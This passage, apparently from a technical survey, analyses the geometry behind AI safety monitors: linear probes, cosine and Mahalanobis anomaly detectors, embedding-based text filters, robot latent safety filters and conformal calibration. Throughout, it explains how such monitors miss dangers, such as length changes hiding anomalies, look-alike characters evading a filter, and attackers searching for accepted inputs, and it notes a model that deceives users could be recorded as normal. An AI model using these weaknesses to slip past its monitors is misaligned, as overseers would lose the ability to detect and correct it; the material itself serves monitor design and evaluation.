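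A probe along the difference between class averages is more vulnerable. Suppose the average harmful and harmless vectors differ by 5 along a direction with variance 1 and by 5 along another with variance 1,000. The difference vector is (5, 5), so the average scores differ by 50, but the scores have a standard deviation of about 158, which gives an AUROC of 0.59. A probe that used only the direction with variance 1 would have an AUROC above 0.999.

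The table shows which detectors change when someone modifies the vectors and refits the detector.

| Detector | Subtracting an offset | Rescaling directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, unregularised, unique best fit | No change | No change |
| Linear probe, penalty on w only | No change | Changes |
| Difference of class averages | No change | Changes |
| Cosine to a stored example | Changes | Changes |
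| Euclidean distance or nearest neighbour | No change | Changes |
| Mahalanobis distance | No change | No change |

A change in cosine values doesn't always change the ranking much. Holmström and colleagues used cosine nearest neighbours to measure how much languages mix in a model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and centring changed the result by only 0.003 on average. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues used cosine similarity to search 1,000 recordings for spoken words. With XLSR-53's vectors, 55 percent of the ten closest recordings contained the word, compared with 17 percent for a standard acoustic representation. Anisotropy made the cosines nearly equal in the last layers, so their absolute values weren't informative, but the search still worked there because the small differences between them were.

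### Centring and whitening

Centring requires choosing which average to subtract. An average over harmless chat messages won't centre a stream of program code, and the offset that remains will make all the code look similar. Diera and colleagues computed a separate average for each of their two comparisons, one from code alone and the other from both code and English.

Centring also leaves other unwanted influences in place, such as program length. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the similarity between a programming language and English descriptions correlated with the average length of programs in that language, with an absolute value of up to 0.96. Diera and colleagues therefore compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

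Shravan describes a stronger correction that removes the mean and the few directions with the most variance. It improved the performance of word vectors whose dominant directions mainly reflected word frequency. The same step would prevent a monitor from detecting harm if harm were represented along one of the removed directions.

Whitening rescales instead of removing. With Σ as the covariance matrix, it replaces x with

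Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

so that every direction has variance 1. Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance before it. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, treats whitening as a choice of metric, meaning a rule for how much each direction counts towards lengths and angles.

That choice can help or harm detection. In the earlier example, where normal vectors varied in ten directions, plain distance caught more than 85 percent of shifts of size 5 along one of the ten. If the other 4,086 directions contain slight noise, whitening scales it up to match the variation in the ten, and the detection rate falls to about 2 percent. But if that noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of size 1 along one of those 4,086 directions is 100 standard deviations, and whitening lets a detector easily catch a shift it would otherwise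 miss.

### Is the cosine itself arbitrary?

Cain applied an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer of small image classifiers and its inverse to the weights that read that layer. The predictions stayed the same, but in one network the cosines between images changed by 0.13 on average. Cain reports that roughly 28 percent of nearest neighbours changed, based on an overlap of 0.72 between the old and new lists. That overlap is a share of the two lists combined, so about 1.6 of each image's ten neighbours, or 16 percent, were replaced.

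Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that training itself can leave this choice open. They studied recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. Let X be the table of which users chose which items. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of B are the item vectors. One common training objective minimises

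‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The model's predictions depend only on the product ABᵀ. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, leaves that product unchanged, so the predictions stay the same.

Rescaling does change the cosines between items. Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Tripling the second instead gives a cosine of −0.8. If the same coordinate of each user vector is divided by three, all three versions of the model make identical recommendations. With as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes every pair of different items perpendicular.

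An objective that penalises XA and B separately removes this freedom and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues note that unique cosines aren't necessarily good measures of similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem is training without normalisation. It argues that if training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling the coordinates would break that constraint, whereas normalising after training cannot undo an arbitrary scaling. The proof has a gap, because some rescalings preserve the lengths. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1, and multiplying their coordinates by 1.22 and 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Such cases disappear when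 there are many varied items, so the advice to normalise during training is still sound for most practical embedding models.

The middle layers of language models fit neither case exactly. Most of these models rescale each activation vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer. A rotation would preserve both lengths and cosines, but a general matrix D would change the lengths in ways the next weights couldn't undo. The cosines in a given model may therefore be less arbitrary than in Steck and colleagues' example. But next-token training doesn't directly require them to match similarity in meaning, let alone danger, so an operator who wants to use them would need to check them against labelled pairs from the same model and layer.

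## Anomaly detection in activation space

A linear probe detects only dangers that someone has named and labelled, and anomaly detectors are meant to catch the rest. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by Christiano. An operator records a model's activations during normal operation and flags any episode in which they look different, without trying to understand everything the model does. The operator can then discard or investigate that episode.

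The argument holds only if dangerous episodes differ from the recorded normal ones, the difference appears in the activation vectors, and the detector's distance measure gives vectors from dangerous episodes higher scores than vectors from normal ones.

Dangerous behavior may not be unusual, so an anomaly detector can miss it. If a model already deceives users in ordinary conversations, the operator will record the deception as normal. False alarms are more common, because most unusual inputs are harmless, such as a question in a new language or a file in an unfamiliar format.

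The other two premises depend on geometry. Researchers have tested them mostly on image classifiers, in work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs from outside the distribution a system was built on.

### Two ways to score unusualness

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the standard version of Mahalanobis distance for classifiers. Let μ_c be the average vector of class c, and let Σ be the covariance of the vectors around their own class averages, pooled over all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

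M(x) = min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rewrite the distance to one class as a sum over the principal directions u_i of Σ, with variances λ_i:

Σ_i ⟨u_i, x − μ_c⟩²/λ_i

A displacement of 1 adds 100 to the score along a direction with variance 0.01, but only 0.01 along a direction with variance 100.

The score assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. A language model's activation vectors don't have class labels, so the simplest version uses a single average of all the vectors. Suppose normal vectors form two tight clusters around (−5, 0) and (5, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so an anomaly halfway between the clusters gets a score of 0, the most normal score possible.

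The covariance is also hard to estimate. After subtracting a single average, 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions vary in at most 999 directions. The measured variance is 0 in at least 3,097 directions, so the formula would divide by zero. Operators can add a small constant to every variance or drop those directions, but if they drop them, the detector can't detect any change there.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest stored normal vector, x₍ₖ₎:

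S_k(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

This score assumes nothing about the shape of the normal data, and it would flag the anomaly between the two clusters. But it assumes that new normal inputs land near stored ones and that anomalies don't. It weights all directions equally. A displacement of 1 along a direction with standard deviation 0.1 is extreme, but the score may not show it if stored examples typically lie several units apart along other directions.

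### Vector length as a confounder

The Mahalanobis score works well on some image classifiers and poorly on others that classify equally well. Müller and Hein attribute much of the difference to the length of the vectors. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one class's fitted Gaussian would have nearly the same length. The 1,024-dimensional vectors of the image model SwinV2-B varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Long vectors got high anomaly scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was novel.

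A small change in length can hide a large anomaly. In the earlier example, normal vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, so their squared distance from the mean averages 4,096. Suppose an anomaly shifts a vector by 15 standard deviations along one direction but also makes the rest of it 5 percent shorter. Its squared distance then averages 0.95² × 4,096 + 15², or about 3,922, so judged by distance it looks more normal than a typical normal vector.

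This effect helps explain why detectors sometimes miss plain black or single-colour images, which should be easy to flag. These images often produce small activations and therefore short vectors. With SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis detector failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images.

To remedy this, Müller and Hein divide every vector by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance. SwinV2-B then passed all 17 tests. On NINCO, a collection of novel photographs, the share of novel images that passed as normal fell from 58.2 to 31.3 percent, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal images. Müller and Hein report that the average share across 44 ImageNet models and five collections of novel images fell from 42.5 to 34.9 percent.

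Normalisation made detection slightly worse for three of the 44 models, two of which came from a training recipe that already produced well-behaved lengths. It also discards any information in the length. In the Gaussian example above, every normalised vector would lie at the same distance from the centre, so the detector would have almost no information left to use. Normalisation helps with real image models because their class averages and uneven spread make direction informative.

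### Predicting success from normal data

An operator who can't foresee the anomalies can't measure how well a detector catches them, so it would help to predict the detector's performance from normal data alone.

Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to predict how well a model detects novel images, using many pretrained image models. Classification accuracy was an unreliable predictor, but two properties of the models' vectors for normal images did better in combination. The first is the local intrinsic dimension, m, estimated from the distances to each vector's 50 nearest neighbours. The second is how quickly variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next, measured as the slope, s, of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances. Models with a lower product m·|s| tended to detect novel images better.

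The useful directions also differed between models. Some models performed best with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of them. One vision transformer performed best with mainly low-variance directions, which an operator might have discarded as noise.

Janiak and colleagues then used the product to choose how strongly to normalise. They replaced each vector x with x/‖x‖^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives it length 1. Averaged over 12 models and five collections of novel images, the false-positive rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate was 37.2 percent without normalisation, 36.0 percent with β = 1 and 35.3 percent with β chosen from normal data.

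Most of that small gain came from ordinary normalisation. The selection rule also selects a turning point in the product as β changes, which is a maximum in some models and a minimum in others, although the comparison between models would suggest selecting the lowest product. The product is therefore a useful correlate of success, but an operator can't use it to predict how many anomalies a detector will catch.

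Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict which detectors would suit a given classifier. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when novel images were close to the training data, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the images became less similar to it. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a few principal directions reconstruct a vector.

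They trained a predictor on one network architecture, using eight measures of how tightly training vectors cluster by class, and applied it to another. The average performance gap to the best detector was 55 to 80 percent smaller for the predictor's shortlists than for the strongest single detector. But each shortlist was scored by its best member, and an operator without examples of the anomaly would still have to choose one detector from the list.

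### How training can erase the signs of a new domain

Sometimes anomaly detection fails because of the network's vectors rather than the score. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers trained on a single domain, meaning images with a common source and appearance. One example is a network that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into six types.

Every training image is a microscope image, so that property doesn't help distinguish the six types. Preserving it doesn't reduce the training loss, and penalties on large weights favour dropping it. Training also pulls images of the same type towards the same vector. The averages of C classes vary in at most C − 1 directions, so nearly all the variance ends up in those few directions.

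Suppose someone gives the network a satellite photograph, which differs from a tissue image mainly in properties the network has learned to ignore. The photograph's vector may therefore have only a small component outside the class directions, and its component along them may be close to that of one of the tissue types.

A linear model shows how an input can change without changing the activations. Let the input be v = y·a + s, where y is the class (1 or −1), a is a fixed direction and s is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes x = Bv and predicts y from x, with a penalty on the size of B. A nonzero response to directions perpendicular to a would increase the penalty without improving the predictions, so an optimal B maps those directions to zero. If the input changes by a vector δ perpendicular to a, then Bδ = 0, so x stays the same and no detector that reads only x can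 detect the change.

Real networks suppress these directions only partly. Let τ be the root-mean-square length of normal vectors outside the class directions, and τ′ the same length for novel vectors. Pair each novel vector with a normal one so that they match as closely as possible within the class directions, and let ε be the average distance that remains there. The nearest-neighbour score can't differ between two vectors by more than the distance between them. The average difference in score across the pairs is therefore at most

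ε + τ + τ′

If all three terms are small, novel and normal inputs get similar scores. Yang and colleagues state a bound with 4τ² in place of τ + τ′, but their proof supports a term proportional to the lengths, not their squares. Both versions require novel vectors to have small components outside the class directions and to be close to normal vectors within them.

Mahalanobis distance also has this problem, even though dividing by a tiny variance amplifies small displacements. Implementations add a constant λ to each variance so that they can invert the covariance, and this limits the amplification. The part of the vector outside the class directions can add at most its squared length divided by λ.

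The bound limits the absolute gap between scores, but that gap may still be large compared with the variation among normal scores. Detection therefore need not fail completely, and the experimental results are mixed.

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on eight single-domain datasets. They diagnosed collapse by dividing the effective rank of the 2,048-dimensional vectors by the number of training classes. The ratio was between 0.86 and 1.15 for six datasets, which indicates severe collapse. It was about 13 for photographs of waste and 62 for photographs of rocks, whose classes vary more internally. For colon tissue, the effective rank was 5.2, and variation within classes made up only 0.9 percent of total variance.

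The researchers tested each network on images from foreign domains and on new classes from its own domain. The table gives the percentage of normal images that each detector flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95 percent of the novel ones, averaged over the eight datasets. The softmax and energy scores use only the classifier's outputs. DINOv2 is an image model pretrained on many domains.

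| Network and detector | Foreign domain | New class, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, energy | 52.69 | 73.92 |
| ResNet-50, softmax confidence | 51.31 | 73.01 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 34.98 | 70.28 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on one domain, Mahalanobis | 22.30 | 68.30 |
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis | 1.09 | 81.21 |

The false-positive rates above 50 percent on foreign domains come from scores based on the classifier's outputs, which depend almost entirely on the class directions and so miss any signal outside them. The distance scores did better. In 28 of 30 training runs on the six severely collapsed datasets, novel inputs still had more energy outside the class directions than normal inputs did.

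The severity of collapse also didn't determine how well detection worked. The Mahalanobis detector's false-positive rate on foreign domains was 6 percent for a network trained on clothing and 52 percent for one trained on food, though the networks had similar ratios of effective rank to number of classes (0.88 for clothing and 0.97 for food). Collapse weakens the signal, but the claim that every distance score fails holds only under the theorem's conditions.

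The two DINOv2 rows give clearer evidence that narrow training does damage. Fine-tuning on one domain raised the false-positive rate for foreign domains from about 1 percent to 22 percent. But without fine-tuning, DINOv2 was worse at recognising new classes within a domain. On colon tissue, it flagged 0.35 percent of normal images when the novel images came from a foreign domain, and all of them when they showed an unfamiliar type of tissue.

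A detector can therefore be nearly perfect for one kind of novelty and useless for another. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to handle both kinds to some degree by having it predict, alongside its usual task, the part of DINOv2's vectors that doesn't separate the classes. The Mahalanobis false-positive rate fell to 13.94 percent for foreign domains and 59.07 percent for new classes, which is still far too high for most uses in the case of new classes.

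These were all image classifiers with 4 to 67 training classes. A language model learns to predict tens of thousands of tokens across many kinds of text, so its layers should be less likely to collapse in this way. Fine-tuning a model for one narrow task might cause a milder collapse. An operator could check for this by comparing the effective rank of the model's activation vectors on varied text before and after fine-tuning.

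### A test on language models

Johnston and colleagues tested anomaly detectors on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as "Bob". The tasks included arithmetic, judging sentiment and estimating city populations.

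The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used harder questions with new names, some Alice-like and some Bob-like. All the test prompts therefore differed somewhat from the training data, and a good detector had to rank those with Bob-like names as more unusual than the rest.

The best result on Mistral was an average AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.791 for the same method on Llama. This method used unlabelled test data to look for directions in which the test prompts varied more than the normal ones. Detectors that used only normal data, which is all a monitor would have when a danger first occurs, did modestly worse. On Llama, average AUROCs for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

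An earlier version of the test used only the names "Alice" and "Bob". With Mistral and the Mahalanobis score, adding more names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition. Some of the earlier success probably came from detecting an unfamiliar name, the kind of companion feature that also misleads probes.

The best detector on Mistral did almost as well when the faulty rule gave the correct answer (AUROC 0.926) as when it gave a wrong one (0.964). This is useful to an operator who wants to know whether the model is using an abnormal process, but an operator who only wants to catch wrong answers would count detections on correct answers as false alarms.

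Johnston and colleagues found that detection performance depended more on the task than on the anomaly score. Tasks that were easy for one detector were usually easy for others, and detection worked best where a linear boundary separated the two kinds of behaviour well. The anomaly detectors therefore tended to succeed where a labelled probe would also have worked. The tasks were simple, and the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models, so the results can't show how often the method would catch dangerous behaviour that arose on its own.

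### Why a perfect model of normal data is not enough

One possible response to these failures is to replace the Gaussian, which is a crude approximation of normal data, with a more flexible model that could estimate the probability density at every point. The operator could then flag points where the density is low.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this wouldn't settle the matter even if the density were known exactly. Density depends on the coordinates in which we describe the data. If an invertible function f changes the coordinate x to f(x), the new density at that point is

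p(x)/|f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so x = 0.1 looks more anomalous. If we record x³ instead, the density becomes 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is about 0.74 at x = 0.9 and 6.7 at x = 0.1. The ranking reverses, though x and x³ carry the same information. If we record x², the density is 1 everywhere and no point stands out.

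Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can make almost any continuous distribution uniform. The typicality test, a refinement that flags inputs whose log density is far from its average, also fails after such a change, because every input then has exactly the average log density.

A linear change of coordinates multiplies the density by the same factor everywhere, so it doesn't change how density ranks the inputs. But each layer of a neural network transforms the previous layer's vectors nonlinearly, so two layers could hold the same information and still rank inputs differently. The rescaling x/‖x‖^β is also invertible unless β = 1, and the best value of β in Janiak and colleagues' tests varied widely between models and collections of novel images.

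An operator can avoid the dependence on coordinates by using the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the second density requires a description of the anomalies, which anomaly detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When detection is learnable

Learning theory makes the need for such a description precise. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of situations, each with a normal distribution and an anomalous one. A learning method receives examples only from the normal distribution. Detection is learnable if a single method works in every situation in the set, meaning that its error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest its family of detectors can achieve in that situation as the number of examples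 grows.

If the set contains every possible situation, detection isn't learnable for any family with at least two different detectors. This is because normal and anomalous inputs can overlap, and normal examples don't show how common anomalies are in the overlap.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- The family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For linear probes this is d + 1.
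- Every point is one that some detector in the family would flag.
- There is no limit to how many points a detector in the family can accept as normal.

They prove similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty isn't just a matter of choosing the threshold.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that allowing every conceivable detector doesn't help. Suppose normal data are spread over the interval from 0 to 1, and all anomalies fall on one point in it that normal data never hit. Normal examples contain no information about where that point is. A detector that accepts nearly all normal data must accept nearly every point in the interval, so it will almost certainly accept the anomalous one.

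If a share α of test inputs is anomalous, every detection method has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some situation where normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap. With 10 percent anomalies, this minimum is 9 percent, only one point below the error of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

Detection becomes learnable when the operator knows more about the situation. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results. In the middle column, the number of normal examples needed may depend on the unknown situation. In the last column, a number fixed in advance is enough for every possible situation.

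| What the operator knows | Learnable? | Learnable with a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous regions don't overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known size limit |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known size limit |
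| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and normal data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

A version of the no-free-lunch theorem applies to the last column. Suppose that, for every N, there are N points that could be split between normal and anomalous in every possible way, and that probability can be distributed in any way within each region. Then no fixed number of examples is enough, because the examples may include only a few of the points, and each of the others could be normal or anomalous.

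If every anomaly is known to be more than a distance r from every normal vector, the operator can use a simple method that resembles the nearest-neighbour detector. It accepts any vector within r of a stored normal example and flags everything else. This never misses an anomaly, and storing more examples reduces false alarms.

However, the detector can need an enormous number of examples. Suppose normal vectors evenly fill a ball of radius 2r. In d dimensions, this ball has 2ᵈ times the volume of a ball of radius r, so at d = 4,096 the detector needs at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ examples to avoid flagging more than half of all normal vectors. In ten dimensions, that minimum is 512. Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps this detector greatly, but nobody has shown that dangerous activation vectors are separated from harmless ones by a known distance.

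Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable. If the vectors are bounded and there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal data, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector is nearly optimal for both false alarms and misses, whatever the anomalies are. For standard neural-network detectors, if normal and anomalous data don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when there are finitely many possible inputs. Activation vectors stored on a computer meet this condition because their precision is finite, but 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each allow 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different vectors, so the result gives no useful guarantee for a realistic number of examples.

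The theorems concern worst cases, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Müller and Hein's results are consistent with this explanation. But the operator also needs evidence that dangerous inputs have those properties, which can't be obtained from normal data.

### False alarms can be bounded, but detection cannot

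The calibration guarantee described earlier lets an operator limit false alarms without knowing anything about the anomalies. But many different monitors meet the same limit because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, infinitely many regions contain 95 percent of the normal data. Suppose a score has a standard normal distribution on harmless inputs. One monitor could flag values more than 1.96 from zero, and another could flag only values within 0.063 of zero. Both have a false-positive rate of 5 percent, but the first catches an anomaly at 3 and misses one at 0, while the second does the opposite. An operator with only harmless data has no reason to prefer either monitor.

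No amount of harmless data can guarantee a detection rate above zero for an unspecified anomaly. Any monitor that doesn't flag everything accepts some region of activation space, and if all the anomalies produce vectors in that region, the monitor catches none of them. More calibration data make the estimate of the false-positive rate more precise but don't rule this out.

A guarantee becomes possible once someone specifies the anomaly, even loosely. The distance detector in the earlier Gaussian example caught nearly all shifts of 20 standard deviations in any direction, so the operator had to assume only the size of the shift. Tests on known attacks can also bound the miss rate for further attacks drawn from the same source. But a new kind of danger may produce a smaller shift or none at all.

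## Safety filters that measure distance in a latent space

A distance-based filter starts from known bad examples and blocks whatever lies near one, so it doesn't have to recognise unspecified anomalies. How well it works depends on what the representation places close together.

### Text filters with stored examples

Text filters of this kind usually compare embeddings, each a single vector that a model produces for a whole text. Microsoft offers one in its Azure cloud service. A customer supplies a few samples of unwanted text or images, and the filter uses embedding search to look for similar content. Training a custom classifier on the same platform can take several hours.

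Other systems also store harmless examples. *Class-RAG* (2024) retrieves the nearest safe and unsafe examples and gives them to a language model, which makes the decision. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines kNNGuard, a filter that stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. The filter compares a new prompt with them twice, once using a language model's last-token activation vectors and once using a small sentence model's embeddings, and uses the more confident result.

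Distance in an embedding space reflects topic, wording and intent together. Suppose that topic accounts for 90 percent of every embedding's squared length and intent for 10 percent, that different topics have perpendicular directions, and that harmful and harmless intent have opposite directions. A stored harmful request about explosives then has a cosine similarity of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with a harmless question about explosives, but only 0.1 with a harmful request about poisons. Any similarity threshold low enough to block the request about poisons also blocks the harmless question. A linear probe along the intent direction would classify all three correctly.

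Distances between real embeddings can fail to reflect differences in meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differed by two words had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. The filter *Sentra-Guard* (2025) flagged harmless prompts with terms such as "bomb calorimeter", a laboratory instrument. The one attack it missed in the same test replaced letters with look-alike characters, which made the prompt less similar to the stored attacks. Its developers added these cases to the stored examples, but a different technical term or disguise could cause the same errors.

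Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, measured how well similarity works when topic can't help. The test scored a model's responses by their cosine with the average embedding of known safe responses. If μ_s and μ_u are the average safe and unsafe embeddings, safe responses outscore unsafe ones by an average of

(‖μ_s‖² − ⟨μ_u, μ_s⟩)/‖μ_s‖

The average score of safe responses minus that of unsafe responses can be negative. If the safe mean is μ_s = (0.6, 0.1) and the unsafe mean is μ_u = (0.7, −0.1), the difference is −0.07, so unsafe responses are, on average, scored as more similar to the safe mean than safe responses are. Developers can't detect this from safe examples alone, because the sign depends on μ_u. Scoring along μ_s − μ_u guarantees that safe responses score higher on average.

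On two human-labeled datasets in which safe and unsafe responses answered the same prompts, similarity to the safe average had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.55 across four embedding models, and the difference direction had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.74. Kadadekar then set thresholds meant to let through 5 percent of unsafe responses. On one of the datasets, the safe average rejected 94 to 96 percent of safe responses, and the difference direction rejected 74 to 85 percent. Logistic regression on the same embeddings had a higher AUROC on both datasets, so the embeddings contained information that similarity to an average did not use.

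Training can make a filter more sensitive to intent. For every category of harm, the classifier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) learns from harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones and change only the intent or framing. It therefore can't classify the training prompts correctly by recognising topics alone.

### Do embeddings have too few dimensions?

A theorem about search engines might seem to set a limit on these filters. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a search engine needs if every possible set of q documents from a collection of N must be the top result for some query. Queries and documents are vectors of length 1, and each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number of dimensions must then satisfy

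d ≥ ln binom(N, q) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof counts query vectors. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which in d dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the embedding therefore needs at least 12 dimensions for pairs and 52 for sets of ten.

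No embedding can achieve a margin of γ = 0.1 for sets of 100, although the bound gives 425 dimensions for this case. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the largest possible margin for sets of size q is about 1/(2√q), or 0.05 for sets of 100, however many dimensions are used. They also prove that a margin of this order needs a dimension proportional to q·log(N/q), the same growth that basis pursuit needs to recover sparse features. The dimension therefore grows only logarithmically with N, the size of the collection.

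An ordinary safety filter only has to decide whether a request is close enough to any stored example. The theorem doesn't limit such a filter, because it applies to systems that must be able to retrieve every possible set of stored examples. If an operator has a finite list of requests with different embeddings, the filter can store every harmful one and block anything within a tiny radius of it. This blocks exactly the harmful requests on the list, even in one dimension. The hard part is blocking harmful requests that nobody has stored.

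The bound applies if an operator represents each policy by a single vector and blocks every request whose score against that vector exceeds a threshold. With γ = 0.1, supporting a separate policy for every set of ten request types out of a million takes at least 52 dimensions. Common embeddings have hundreds or thousands, so this lower bound is not evidence that they have too few.

Weller and colleagues' experiment also shows that embedding models can fail even when they have enough dimensions. They wrote 46 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 queries, each with two correct answers. Vectors optimised directly for the task solved it in 12 dimensions. The single-vector embedding models they tested had up to 4,096 dimensions, yet none placed even 60 percent of the correct descriptions in the top two. The models had not learned to arrange these texts as the task required.

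### How a robot's latent safety filter decides

Robots provide a clearer test because a simulator can show whether an action was dangerous. Some robots plan with a world model, a network that turns camera images into a vector called a latent and predicts the next latent for each possible action. A latent safety filter checks the latent predicted for the planner's proposed action and, if it looks unsafe, substitutes a backup action such as braking.

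Being far from a failure isn't enough, since a fast car may be unable to stop before it reaches a wall. The filter therefore uses a value function, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on. Let ℓ(z) be the safety margin at latent z, with higher values being safer. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the value is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(next latent after action a)}

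The minimum records the worst point on the path, and the maximum assumes that the robot chooses its best escape.

Most such filters have a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure at run time with an image, for example of objects in a forbidden part of a table. The system encodes the image as a latent z_c, passes z and z_c through a small trained network called a projector, and sets the margin to minus the cosine between the outputs. Suppose the next latent has a cosine of 0.2 with the failure image, but even the best escape passes through a latent with a cosine of 0.7. The value is then −0.7. If the threshold is −0.6, the value is below it, so the filter intervenes although the robot is not yet near the failure.

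The projector determines which similarities the filter measures. In a simulated driving task with one car, Agrawal and colleagues trained it so that the cosine similarity of two images reflected the distance between the car's positions in them. The filter classified 8 percent of unsafe states as safe with the projector and 48 percent without it. (The paper lists these as false-positive rates, but its precision figures imply that "positive" means safe.) With the projector, the filter also rejected slightly more safe states, 3.4 percent instead of 0.9 percent.

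Agrawal and colleagues trained the system to handle failures that resemble images the world model had already seen, and they leave unfamiliar failures to future work. Training the projector also requires detailed labels of how similar two situations are, even though the system can accept a new failure image at run time.

### Conformal calibration

A filter's score has no natural cut-off. Conformal calibration chooses one from examples, and it works with any score. An operator who wants to limit accepted hazards can proceed as follows:

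1. Fix the representation and the score, with higher scores meaning more danger.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in training, and compute their scores.
3. Choose the permitted miss rate δ, multiply it by n + 1 and round down.
4. Count up that many places from the lowest hazard score, and refuse every action that scores at least as high as the one found there.

Suppose nine hazards score 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.60, 0.68, 0.74, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97, and the operator permits a miss rate of 20 percent. Since 0.2 × 10 = 2, the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.42. If a tenth hazard comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest two places, which has a 20 percent chance of happening.

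The argument requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new hazards is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. An attacker who searches for inputs the filter accepts violates it, and a model update that changes the scores may too. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) warns that the guarantee may also fail when successive observations depend on one another, as a robot's do.

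The calibration guarantee described at the start used harmless cases to limit false alarms, whereas this one uses hazards to limit misses. It does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. The filter would accept ten safe actions if they all scored below 0.42 and refuse all ten if they scored above it, with the same bound on missed hazards.

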